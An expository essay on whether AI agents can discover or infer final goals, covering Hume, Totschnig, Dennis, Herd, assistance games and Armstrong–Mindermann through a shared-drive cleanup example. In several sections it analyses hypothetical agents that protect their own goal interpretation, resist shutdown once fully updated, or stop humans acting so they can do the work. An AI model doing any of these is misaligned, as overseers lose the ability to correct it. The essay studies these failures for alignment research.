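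For Hume, people can call a desire unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if the person who has it chooses means that won't work. In both cases the fault lies in the belief. He even said that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

Suppose the agent learns that finance opens Exports every morning, that Video is the only copy of its footage and that nobody can undo a deletion. These facts greatly improve its model, but if the goal is still free ≥ 200, all fourteen plans still achieve it, including the ones that delete Video. The new facts can affect which plan the agent chooses only if it already has a goal that concerns finance or the footage.

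Hume allowed that facts can end desires for means. If he wants a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, he stops wanting it once somebody convinces him that it doesn't. He also becomes indifferent to an action he wanted to take for the sake of a further good once he finds that it won't bring about that good. Similarly, facts about the footage can show that 200 GB is the wrong figure.

People often cite Aristotle alongside Hume because he wrote that "we deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. They assume the end and work backwards from it to something they can do now, much as backward search does. But Aristotle thought some ends were better than others. He held that a good person wishes for what is truly good, while a bad person may wish for anything. He therefore supports the claim that deliberation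 starts from an end, but not Hume's claim that reason can't criticise one.

Fehige's *Instrumentalism* (2001) defines the position closest to Hume's as the view that the choice of means can be more or less rational, but ends can't. He adds that the view's plausibility depends on what counts as an end. On his account, something is dear to a person if she would be pleased when she fully pictured it, so people can be ignorant of their own ends. The manager may feel no attachment to the old projects until somebody describes what is in them. The description then reveals what the manager cares about, but only because the manager was already disposed to react that way.

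Philosophers disagree about whether Hume was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* explains that almost everyone accepts that taking suitable means to one's ends is part of practical rationality, but whether it is the whole is controversial. Some philosophers hold that people can also reason about ends. The argument about planning doesn't depend on who is right. Even if some facts show which ends are worth having, a planner's search contains no step that turns such a fact into a new goal. A system that could recognise those facts and act on them would be doing something besides planning.

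### When the agent's understanding changes

Totschnig rejects the finality argument because it treats an agent's goal as separate from its understanding of the world. He concedes that two more obvious objections are inconclusive. The first is that humans sometimes change their deepest goals, but defenders of the argument reply that human minds are messy and never had a single final goal. The second is that the ability to reconsider one's goals seems a mark of intelligence, but they reply that this may only be true of human intelligence.

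Totschnig's main objection has two parts, and the first concerns what a goal means. He cites the philosopher Steve Petersen, who asked whether an object still counts as a paper clip if all the paper, and everyone who might have clipped it, has been turned into such objects. If the AI decides that it doesn't, the AI won't convert the universe into them. Totschnig argues that more precise wording doesn't remove the problem, because technical terms rest on scientific theories that may be wrong. An agent with an old goal about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed was released in burning, would have to decide whether to interpret the goal as the people who set it understood it or as they would have understood it with modern knowledge.

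The shared drive could raise a similar question if the company moved its files to a service that charges by use and has no fixed capacity. "Free space" would no longer refer to anything definite. The agent might conclude that the goal is now meaningless, that the service has unlimited free space, or that the company really wanted to keep its storage bill down.

Totschnig seems right that learning can change what an agent does in pursuit of the same goal. But the agent still needs a standard for choosing among readings of that goal. If it asks what the company would have wanted if the company had known about the move, it is relying on a further goal of doing what the company wants. If it has no such goal, its choice of reading may depend on accidents of how it learns. Totschnig stresses that nobody can predict the outcome. His objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that designers can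 permanently fix an AI's goal, but a weaker reason to think that the AI would arrive at a better one.

The second part concerns whether the agent regards the goal as valid. He argues that a general AI would understand that the reason to pursue a goal comes from some value the goal serves. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid given the values it recognised. In an earlier paper, he considered four theories of where values come from (the objective world, reason itself, evolution, and the individual will) and argued that, under any of them, we should expect a general AI to change its original goal.

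This direct challenge to the last premise can be disputed, although Totschnig calls it incontrovertible. Hume would say that a goal can be a brute fact about an agent, like being thirsty, and that an agent could understand everything people believe about values without that understanding affecting what it pursues. The challenge works only if a sufficiently intelligent agent will be motivated by a value it recognises. If so, such an agent could discover a final goal, though by insight into values and not by searching for plans. Otherwise, it will act on values only if it already has a goal or disposition to do so.

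### When the agent reasons imperfectly

Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, replied to Totschnig from a computer science perspective. She agrees that AI systems may well change their goals, but for a different reason. The proof that an agent never gains by switching goals assumes that the agent predicts the results of its actions perfectly. She argues that no agent can do this, because a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality. An agent that would never knowingly change its goal might therefore do so by mistake.

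This could happen on the shared drive if the agent reads its standing instructions from a file in Projects. Suppose it archives the folder to make space. The next time it starts, it finds only an older version of its instructions elsewhere. Its goal has changed because it didn't foresee what moving the folder would do, not because it discovered a better one.

Dennis also points out that a practical agent may not maximise anything. With limited time, it may settle for the first action that is good enough. It may prefer a safe action to a risky one with a higher expected score, or prefer any action that satisfies some logical rule. Such an agent could deliberately choose an action that changes its score, even though a strict maximiser would reject it. This is a sound objection to the claim that goals never change. But the agent's present score determines what counts as good enough, and the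 rule about preferred actions also has to be supplied. Neither gives the agent a way to find out that its goal was wrong.

In her reply, Dennis notes that much of the debate about advanced AI assumes an agent that tries to raise a score without limit, as in "maximise paper clips". A planner with a yes-or-no goal would instead aim for "enough paper clips". A planning system need not have a single final goal, and researchers have studied how it can select among several, but Dennis knows of no widely agreed mechanism for adding new ones.

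Dennis considers whether values could fill that gap if scores were arranged in a hierarchy. A higher-level score for serving humanity would switch a lower-level one from paper clips to something else once there were enough paper clips. She expects that Totschnig would still deny such a system full autonomy, because the top score is fixed. She is less sure that it lacks full autonomy, since it would adopt and drop goals so flexibly that many people would call it fully autonomous.

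Dennis also reviews systems that represent values separately from goals. In one, an "ethical governor" vetoes an autonomous weapon's choice of target if that choice breaks symbolic rules based on the laws of war. A later system can also direct the planner to consider new options. In a third, an agent learns two reward functions, one for the goal and one for ethical constraints, and weighs them against each other. Such systems generally use values to restrict how the agent pursues its goal, though Dennis sees no reason in principle why values couldn't also lead the agent to adopt new goals.

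On the shared drive, a rule that deleting irreplaceable work is bad could block the plans that delete Video, or lead the agent to add a condition to its goal. Adding the condition would improve an incomplete goal, as Totschnig hopes, but the agent would be using a value that somebody wrote or that training produced.

### Why there should be a fixed final goal at all

The debate so far has mostly assumed that an agent has one final goal at the top. In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, a question on the forum LessWrong, Nostalgebraist (2022) asks why anyone should expect that of advanced AI. Nostalgebraist calls the assumed structure a "wrapper", an outermost loop that pursues a fixed goal and decides when to use the AI's abilities. For example, an AI might be very good at chess because it has a routine for winning, while the wrapper only decides when to play. Nostalgebraist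 accepts that an AI with a wrapper would protect its goal, but sees no explanation of why training would produce a wrapper. Humans became far more capable than other apes without one, and their goals often change.

Rob Bensinger answers that unstable goals tend to become stable. In Bensinger's example, Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice and werewolf Alice want different things, so each has a reason to restrain or change the other. They might also agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal to avoid fighting. This explains why a capable agent might settle on one goal, but that goal could be whichever one happened to be strongest at the time.

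Roger Dearnaley uses Gandhi to explain why the wrapper design is bad. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would turn him into a murderer, because he doesn't want to kill people. Similarly, an agent that judges every change by its current utility function will always refuse to replace that function, even if its designers made a mistake. Dearnaley calls such agents dogmatic, and prefers agents that are uncertain what their utility function should be and learn about it from people.

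Quintin Pope doubts that learning systems have a single goal to protect. In Pope's account, they have many values, which depend on the situation and change as the system encounters new situations. Ordinary values such as honesty and kindness may give a person little guidance on which charity to support. Classical utilitarianism, which recommends whatever produces the most total welfare, offers an answer, but it may also recommend things that conflict with the person's other values. The person can then modify it, restrict it to certain questions or reject it. Pope thinks AI systems would naturally do this kind of moral philosophy too.

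Pope's account weakens the fourth premise considerably. If an agent has several goals, it can use some to judge the others, and it may have good reasons to add a new one. The shared-drive agent might be inclined both to do as the company says and to avoid destroying people's work. The first inclination permits any of the fourteen plans, but the second gives it a reason to add a condition that every folder still exists. The agent would improve its goal by thinking about it. But it can't show by planning that these inclinations are the right ones to start from, and an agent with different inclinations would have amended the goal differently.

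### Goals as models of how the world should be

The argument might also depend on too simple a notion of a goal. In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo (2026) suggests replacing utility functions with goal-models. A goal-model is the same type of thing as a world-model, except that it represents how an agent wants the world to be. Ngo admits that the idea is still undeveloped, partly because he doesn't know exactly what a world-model is.

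He describes utility functions as "global but shallow". They can score almost any state of the world, but usually by simple features such as how much people consume. He describes goal-models as "local but deep". For example, an architect with a vision of a great cathedral knows how its parts should fit together and keeps adjusting the work to bring it closer to that ideal, but might be unable to sensibly score a very different cathedral.

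A goal-model could help with underspecified goals. For the shared drive, it might be a detailed picture of a well-kept drive in which new footage fits, people can open what they use every day, and all work has at least two copies. The agent could compare each plan's outcome with the whole picture, and would notice a missing Exports folder even if the request didn't mention it. A commenter on Ngo's post adds that such a model might hold up better if part of the goal turns out to make no sense, because the other parts show what the faulty part was for.

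However, the agent has to get the picture from somewhere. On the related problem of how people choose which goals to pursue, Ngo suggests that they do it by maintaining identities such as "I'm a good person". When another commenter asked where identities come from, one reply was that people choose those that fit their earlier identities, and that these ultimately go back to what the brain rewarded. This is another chain of further goals, and it ends in something nobody planned. A richer goal can also be wrong in more ways. If the agent's picture comes from companies that delete old projects every year, the agent may fill the gap in this company's request with a habit that the company doesn't share.

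### Agents that examine their own goals

Language-model agents complicate the argument because they may not know what their final goals are. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (Herd, 2025) describes a hypothetical future agent that is sorting product reviews. After finishing each part of the job, the agent asks why it was doing that part and moves up to the goal it served. When it reaches the user's request, it could stop, or it could ask why it follows requests at all. The user's goal looks much like another derived goal, and any goal above it is implicit in the model's weights.

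Herd accepts that an agent has little reason to question its top goal if the only result would be a different goal. An agent fetching coffee won't succeed by deciding to do something else. But an agent that understands its goal poorly is likely to pursue it poorly, so it has a reason to find out what the goal is. It might conclude that its goal is to follow instructions, as its developers hope. It might also conclude that preventing harm means forcing people to be safe, or that it can supply goals without any humans. Whichever interpretation it reaches, goal preservation might then lead it to try to stop its future self from changing it.

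Training could discourage such reasoning, since an agent that switches goals partway through a task usually fails it. Herd doubts that this would be enough, because the pressure weakens once the agent stops switching during training, and the same training rewards careful thought about what a goal means.

The evidence is thin. As of September 2025, Herd had found no experiments that directly tested this possibility. He held one long conversation with Claude Opus 4.1 in which the model produced many of his arguments, including the idea of protecting its interpretation from later change. But the model needed a lot of prodding, and many of his questions restated his own concerns.

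If Herd is right, an agent could learn something about its final goal by reasoning. Some of what it learned would be self-knowledge, which the argument allows because the agent already had the goal. But Herd also thinks that several different goals could have produced the behaviour seen in training. In that case the agent's own goal is underspecified in much the same way as the company's request. Its past behaviour fits all the candidate goals, so it would have to choose among them by some other standard.

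### What the argument leaves open

These objections show that final goals can change, that an agent with several goals can use some to improve others, and that real agents may be poorly described as having one fixed goal. None of them shows that planning alone can find a final goal. The argument is therefore best read as a limit on where a standard can come from, and it does not rule out two kinds of discovery.

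An agent can discover that a derived goal is wrong, for example when it finds that the footage needs more than 200 GB. But it can do this only if it knows what the goal was for, and the encoding of the shared drive didn't include that.

An agent can also discover what somebody else wants, provided that it already has the goal of serving that person. Finance needs Exports on the drive, which rules out every plan that removes Exports if the agent's final goal is to give the company what it wants, but makes no difference if its final goal is free ≥ 200. The other shortest plans all delete a folder, so an agent serving the company also has a reason to find out whether the company can spare one of those folders.

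The agent can look for evidence of what the company wants in logs, notes and conversations, because what the company wants is a fact about the company. Goal preservation even helps here, because an agent that keeps the goal of serving the company has a reason to replace free ≥ 200 whenever it finds that the company meant something else.

Somebody still has to supply that higher goal, and "give the company what it wants" is imprecise. The manager and the finance team may want different things, and the agent can't work out by planning alone whose wishes should count. If the manager hasn't decided what to do with the old projects, there is no fact yet for the agent to find.

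## Inferring a goal that the user has but did not state

The manager may know what should happen to the old folders but not have said so. In that case, the agent can try to discover the goal from what the manager does and says. Most methods of goal inference are based on Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a new observation should change the probability of each candidate goal.

### Updating on what the user does

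Suppose the agent considers two possible goals for the shared drive, both of which require 200 GB of free space. Under "delete", the company wants old folders permanently deleted, perhaps because the archive charges by the gigabyte. Under "archive", it wants to keep every folder somewhere. Based on earlier requests, the agent starts with a probability of 0.7 for "delete" and 0.3 for "archive", which together form its prior.

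The agent then finds in a log that the manager recently archived an old folder on another drive. It estimates that a manager who wanted old folders gone would do this with probability 0.2, and one who wanted to keep them would do it with probability 0.8. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the observation under that goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(archive | observation) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

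If the log shows a second archived folder, the same calculation starting from 0.63 gives 0.87.

| Evidence | "Delete" | "Archive" | "Keep Exports on the drive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| One archived folder | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Two archived folders | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0 |

This calculation treats the second folder as fresh evidence. If the manager archived both folders in one sitting because a colleague asked, the agent should count them as little more than one observation. Whether 0.87 is high enough to act on depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do and on the value of information, which is how much better the agent expects to do if it learns the answer before acting.

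The last column shows a worse problem. The agent never listed the goal of keeping Exports on the drive, so that goal has a prior of zero and no evidence can make it more probable. If that is what the manager wants, the agent will, even while handling the evidence correctly, become steadily more confident in "archive", move Projects and Exports to the archive, and leave the finance team without its folder.

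The calculation therefore needs a list of candidate goals and a model of how the manager would behave under each one, and the log contains neither.

### A game with a hidden goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned goal inference into a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It has these parts:

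```
S          the states of the world
A_H, A_R   the actions open to the human and to the robot
T          the probability of each next state, given the
           present state and both actions
Θ          the possible goals, each written as a parameter θ
R          the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the same for both players
P₀         the probabilities of the starting state and of θ
γ          a discount on later rewards, between 0 and 1
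```

The starting state and θ are drawn at random from P₀. Only the human observes θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and then see each other's actions. Both try to maximise the same expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by γ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want a robot that "always has the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human", so that learning about the human's desire for coffee only changes how the robot serves that objective. A robot that instead adopted the goal it inferred from watching somebody in the morning would end up wanting coffee for itself. The game thus gives the robot a higher goal, which planning alone can't supply, and the robot has to find out what that goal requires. The parameter θ is also fixed, so the game suits only a manager who has already decided what they want.

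They proved that the best joint strategy can be found by solving a planning problem for a single agent that can't observe everything. In that problem, the robot needs to remember only the present state and its current probabilities for θ. The Bayesian calculation above is therefore one part of playing the game well. Planning problems of this kind are usually very hard to solve exactly.

Because both players share the reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. If the robot expects the person to act this way, it learns from the two paperclips only that θ is above 0.5. If it considered all values equally likely beforehand,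 its average estimate is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's choice loses 0.04 in the first step but adds 3.2 to the value of what the robot makes.

A robot that interprets people as if they were acting alone can also become impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure. At one point, the shape the person wants needs a block at the side. For another shape that the robot has in mind, a block at the side or on top would do equally well. The robot therefore expects a side block for certain under the first shape and half the time under the second. If its prior for the first shape is b, a side block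 raises this to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

A prior of 0.3 rises only to 0.46, so the robot builds the second shape. Placing a block on top would only strengthen its wrong inference. For any prior below one third, the person can do nothing at this point to stop the robot from completing the wrong shape.

The robot can resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the person chose the move to signal their goal. Someone who wanted the second shape, and knew that the robot was watching, would have put the block on top to avoid ambiguity, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in a certain class of assistance games, a robot that interprets actions this way learns the goal in a single step. Other researchers worry that this method fails when people aren't trying to signal anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still makes the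 robot respond more to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome.

### The stated goal as evidence

A request is also an action by the user, so an agent can treat it as evidence of the user's goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) developed this idea for reward functions, well before language models became common as agents. In the paper's example, an engineer thinking of lawns and dirt paths writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which the reward function doesn't penalise, and drives into it.

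Their method assumes that a designer tends to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the environment she has in mind. Let w be the intended reward, w̃ the one she wrote, and M̃ that environment. Then

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β × the expected true reward of what the robot does in M̃ if it follows w̃)

where β measures how good she is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule turns this around to give a probability for each possible w. Since M̃ contained no lava, a reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour there. The reward she wrote is therefore no evidence about lava either way, and a cautious robot avoids it. In a small grid world, the robot with this method went round the lava that the literal robot drove through.

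The same reasoning applies to the shared drive. If the manager was picturing a drive full of duplicates and old drafts, they could have said "free up space" whether or not they cared about irreplaceable footage. When the agent discovers that Video is the only copy, it shouldn't read the request as permission to delete it.

The method makes the robot so cautious that it also avoids unfamiliar ground that is safe. The robot also has to know what environment the designer had in mind. An engineer can usually supply a record of her tests, but a one-line request comes with nothing comparable.

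### Helping to build a house without the blueprint

For years, researchers tried assistance games only on tiny problems, with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) moved to a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. Only the human sees the blueprint of the house. The grid has 11 × 10 × 10 cells and ten block types, including air, which allows more than 10^400 possible goals. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

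Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts an agent's behaviour towards whatever has earned reward. PPO learned to build a house when it knew the blueprint, but was almost no help when it didn't. They think this is because it had to learn to guess the goal and to act on that guess at the same time, from one noisy signal. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any.

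AssistanceZero, which extends the chess and Go program AlphaZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. One part of its neural network predicts the goal, a blueprint, by giving a probability for each type of block in each cell. A second part predicts the human's next action, a third suggests actions for the assistant, and a fourth estimates future reward. A tree search uses these predictions to simulate sequences of moves and choose the assistant's next one. During training, the network learns from the search's choices, the human's actual next actions, and the true blueprints.

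| Assistant | Human's actions | House completed | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 70.8% | – |
| PPO, basic version | 203 | 71.6% | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 191 | 74.1% | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 79.8% | 27.0% |

The human in these tests was a program that imitated recorded players. The best version of PPO had extra help, including a reward based only on the assistant's own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a reward could be dangerous because it might lead an assistant to stop the human from acting so that it could do the work itself. AssistanceZero did just as well when they switched off its search after training, so its advantage didn't come from extra computation during the game.

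They then tested AssistanceZero with 16 real people. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, AssistanceZero scored 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the player broke a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks itself.

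The assistants' performance depended heavily on the model of the human used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight models and tested each assistant with all of them. Assistants did worst when trained with a simulated human that built almost optimally, and best when trained with one that combined planning with imitation of real players. The recordings used for imitation came from only five people in 18 sessions.

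This is strong evidence that an agent can infer a complicated goal by watching, at least under favourable conditions. Every participant had a complete blueprint on the screen, and the houses came from the same collection as the training houses. The company's manager, by contrast, has no blueprint of a tidy drive, and the agent has not been trained on ten thousand examples of one.

### A list of goals that can grow

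Language models make it possible to write candidate goals as sentences. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines an assistance game in which θ is a user's intent expressed in natural language and the players can talk to each other. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, go further by letting the list of candidate goals change during the conversation, which they call an open-universe assistance game.

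In one example, a user asks an agent to buy cake ingredients, then specifies a vanilla cake for twelve, and adds "no dairy" after the agent asks a question. No one could have listed all these goals beforehand. The formal model replaces the single fixed θ with a set of goals that can change at each step, and the reward is the number of current goals the agent satisfies. Counting them equally is convenient but crude, since leaving out dairy for an allergic guest matters more than finding the right brand of flour.

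Exact inference over such an open list is impossible in practice, so Ma and colleagues use language models to approximate it. After each round of conversation, a model proposes new sets of goals and removes unlikely ones. In one version of the method, it also compares the remaining sets in pairs and picks the more likely set in each pair, given what the user has said. A set's score depends on how many comparisons it wins. The score only ranks the sets on the list against each other, so a wrong set can score highly if the others are worse.

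In a small test on 30 multiple-choice questions, pairwise comparison picked the right answer every time from lists of 20 candidates that included it in several wordings. Accuracy fell to 33.3% when the method had to choose from model-generated candidates, which were not guaranteed to include the right answer. A model that answered from the full question got 36.7%. Thinking of the right goal is harder than ranking goals, as the prior of zero in the shared drive example also shows.

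Ma and colleagues also tried the method on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. In each, at least one version matched or beat agents that worked from the conversation or a summary of it, at a slightly higher cost per round. Language models played the users and graded the results, so the evidence is weaker than that from the Minecraft study, though people ranked the methods in much the same order in a small comparison. The method's large lead in interpretability is less informative because the grading penalised any agent that didn't display its goals.

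An agent that infers goals while the user is working also has to decide when to commit to a guess. *MindZero* (2026) describes this problem for a helper that watches a person assemble two coloured blocks and must propose possible goals itself. If the helper waits too long, there is little left to help with, but if it commits too early to a wrong goal, it hinders the person until it revises its guess.

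### When the user is wrong about the agent

Users may leave things out of their goals because they misunderstand what the agent can do. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) give the example of a user who asks a household robot for tea and describes how to make it: fetch the ladder, climb up to the good tea leaves, and brew them. The robot can't climb ladders. If it ignored the plan and made tea the easiest way, it would use the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard.

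The plan is useful evidence even though the robot can't carry it out. The robot simulates it in the user's model of the world, where robots can climb, and looks at the state that results. Let G be the stated goal, G* the intended one, and E the set of facts that the user expects to be true at the end. The method assumes that

G ⊆ G* ⊆ E

E then contains everything the user wants, along with facts the user doesn't care about, such as where the ladder ends up. If the robot can make all of E true in its own way, it can go ahead without working out which facts matter. Otherwise it asks about individual facts, starting with those whose answers it expects to be most useful.

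To estimate whether a fact f belongs to the intended goal, the robot uses the effort in the user's plan. Fetching a ladder would be a strange thing to do for just any tea. The robot finds the cheapest plan, in the user's model, that achieves both the stated goal and f, and compares its cost with the cost of the user's plan:

P(f is in G*) ∝ exp(−β × |cost of the user's plan − cost of the cheapest plan for G and f|)

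The closer the two costs are, the better f explains why the user went to the trouble.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tried this on 25 standard planning problems, removing one condition from each goal. In 13 of them, the robot found a suitable plan without asking anything. In the others it had to ask questions, in one case an average of 29 out of a possible 55. The robot asks about specific conditions, such as whether the user would mind if the tea weren't made with water. Asking whether the goal is complete wouldn't work, because people don't think to mention conditions they take for granted.

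Suppose the manager tells the agent to archive Projects and Video from the shared drive, not realising that the archive can't hold both. The manager evidently expected all three folders to survive and Exports to stay where it is. The agent can't meet both expectations, so it should ask which one the manager could give up. If the manager can't give up either, no plan will work, and the agent should report this instead of choosing for the company.

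The method makes the strong assumption that the robot already knows what the user wrongly believes about it. In practice, the robot would have to infer those beliefs too, and a user who describes a ladder may believe many other things about robots.

In 2026, Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether language models can infer the parts of a user's goal that the user did not state. They generated 500 planning problems in five domains, such as stacking blocks and operating planetary rovers. They deleted one to five goal conditions from the robot's version of each problem and added false beliefs about the starting state to the user's version. Each model received both versions, without the user's full goal, and the plan that the user thought would work. It then had to name every condition the user wanted.

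The best performer, Qwen3.5-27B, found 44% to 75% of the hidden conditions, depending on the domain. It found all of them, without adding any extra ones, in only 15% to 56% of the problems. Gemma-4-26B did this in 8% to 32%. No model produced a question unless instructed to.

When the researchers did instruct the models to ask questions, another language model answered in the user's place. Asking raised Gemma's share of fully correct answers on block-stacking problems from 18% to 55%, but Qwen's best result, on the rover problems, fell from 56% to 52%. Both models added unwanted goals more often after the exchange. With one wording of the instructions, Qwen did so in about 36% of its answers, up from 11%. The simulated user was partly responsible, because it sometimes listed the goals outright and sometimes gave false information.

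These were fairly small open models, and stronger ones would probably do better. The problems were also poorly suited to language models. Nobody has a particular reason to want block 3 on block 4, so a model couldn't use what it knows about people to guess the missing condition. That knowledge would help far more with a missing folder or an overdraft fee.

### The same behaviour under opposite goals

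All these methods assume something about how people's goals affect what they do. The shared-drive agent assumed that a manager who wants to keep folders will usually archive them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an agent can't infer what a person wants from their behaviour without such an assumption.

They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is the decision process, sensible or not, that turns R into behaviour. A pair fits an observed behaviour π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for every behaviour π and every reward function R, some decision process p makes the pair (p, R) fit π. The one-line proof takes p to be the process that produces π whatever the reward is.

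A manager who archives old folders may want to keep them and be good at achieving that goal. Or the manager may want them gone but always choose the action that serves this goal worst, or may have no goal and archive folders out of habit. The log would be the same in all three cases. The second case corresponds to swapping the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 in the Bayesian example. One archived folder then lowers the probability of "archive" from 0.3 to 0.10, and a second lowers it to 0.03.

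More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the agent knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. The problem is also worse than the ambiguities researchers already knew about, because the candidate goals include exact opposites. Doubling every reward, for example, also leaves behaviour unchanged, but it is harmless because the person's preferences stay in the same order. Whatever the agent does here, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

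A natural defence is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a goal and decision process together by the length of the shortest program that describes both. The descriptions of the perverse and sensible managers are almost equally long, because they differ only by a minus sign in front of the goal and another in front of the decision process. The manager with no goals is probably simpler than either, since its description only has to reproduce the behaviour.

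This last point is an argument, not a proof. The argument is that a realistic account of a person has to include many details of human bias. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results also depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, because somebody could design one in which the true explanation is the shortest.

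Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They link this to Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. The manager's goal is still a fact about the manager, but the agent can't infer it from the log without such assumptions. People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

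The theorem doesn't show that goal inference fails in practice. AssistanceZero worked because its designers had recordings of people whose goals they knew, so they could check how those goals affected behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses other methods that learn about behaviour from tasks with known rewards. One estimates a driver's skill by assuming that hitting obstacles is bad, a normative assumption few people would dispute. The paper also notes that methods using only behaviour depend on strong assumptions about how rewards produce that behaviour.

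A language model has probably learned many such assumptions from human writing, which may be why it would never treat the perverse manager as a serious possibility. But it can also learn wrong assumptions. Talking to the user doesn't avoid the theorem either, because an answer is also behaviour. "Please keep the old projects" is evidence about what the manager wants only if the agent assumes that people usually mean what they say.

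### An agent that has learned all it can

Some researchers hoped that uncertainty about the goal would make agents safer as well as more helpful. Suppose the agent is about to delete Video and the manager moves to switch it off. If the agent is certain of its goal, being switched off only prevents it from finishing. If it is uncertain and trying to serve the manager, the manager's action is evidence that deleting Video is a mistake, so the agent has a reason to allow the shutdown. Researchers call an agent "corrigible" if it accepts correction.

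The "fully updated deference" objection is that this safeguard lasts only as long as the agent has something to learn. Once the agent has taken account of all the evidence, it learns nothing new from an attempt to switch it off, so it acts on its final estimate of the goal. If its learning rule was wrong, that estimate may be wrong too, and the agent will resist correction just as if somebody had given it the wrong goal. It may even resist earlier if it expects to learn the goal by watching people, because it may prefer to stay switched on, finish learning and then pursue the goal itself.

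In the shared drive example, the odds in favour of "archive" over "delete" are about 450,000 to 1 after ten archived folders. If the manager then tells the agent to leave Exports alone, the agent assigns zero probability to the goal that would explain the instruction, so it can only treat the instruction as a mistake or as noise.

Keeping the agent permanently uncertain wouldn't solve the problem. If no observation can settle which candidate is right, the best the agent can do is maximise the average of their rewards, weighted by probability:

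P(θ₁) R(θ₁) + P(θ₂) R(θ₂) + …

That average is itself a fixed reward function, and the agent has no more reason to defer about it than about any other.

A defender of assistance games can reply that the example is unfair because it gives the true goal zero probability. If the true goal is among the candidates, and the agent learns and reasons well, it will resist being switched off only when switching it off would be worse by the user's own standards. If it resists when it shouldn't, either its prior was wrong or it reasoned badly. On this view, deference isn't a separate problem, and bad reasoning should become rarer as agents become more capable.

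That diagnosis seems correct, but it doesn't restore the safeguard. Nobody knows how to write a learning rule that would arrive at the right goal even with unlimited evidence, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is one reason for the difficulty. People want an agent to accept correction precisely because its learning rule might be wrong, and uncertainty inside that rule can't protect against an error in the rule itself. Greater capability doesn't help either, because an agent can reason flawlessly from a bad prior and find nothing to correct.

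How much this matters depends partly on how much an agent still has to learn. An agent with a lot left to learn has good reason to defer, so its uncertainty could remain useful for a long time, especially in narrow tasks, and for even longer if researchers improve their models of human behaviour as quickly as agents improve. This also assumes that the agent learns the user's goal without influencing it.

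An agent can avoid giving unlisted goals zero probability more easily than it can identify them or plan for them. In principle, a prior could give some probability to every goal that a computer program can express, but an agent may never be able to calculate with it. A practical substitute is to reserve some probability for "something not on this list". The agent then has to estimate how likely each observation would be under a goal it hasn't thought of, and it can't work out which plan would be best for that goal. But it can avoid deleting anything, and it can treat an instruction that none of its listed goals explains as a sign that the list is incomplete.

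## Asking the user what the goal is

If the agent can't tell whether the company wants old folders deleted or archived, it can ask the manager, whose answer may settle in one sentence what a long log would leave uncertain. But each question takes up somebody's time, and an agent that asks about everything is of little use. Value of information is a way to weigh the benefit of an answer against the time it takes to get. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, trace the idea to work by Lindley and Howard in the 1950s and 1960s.

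### What an answer is worth

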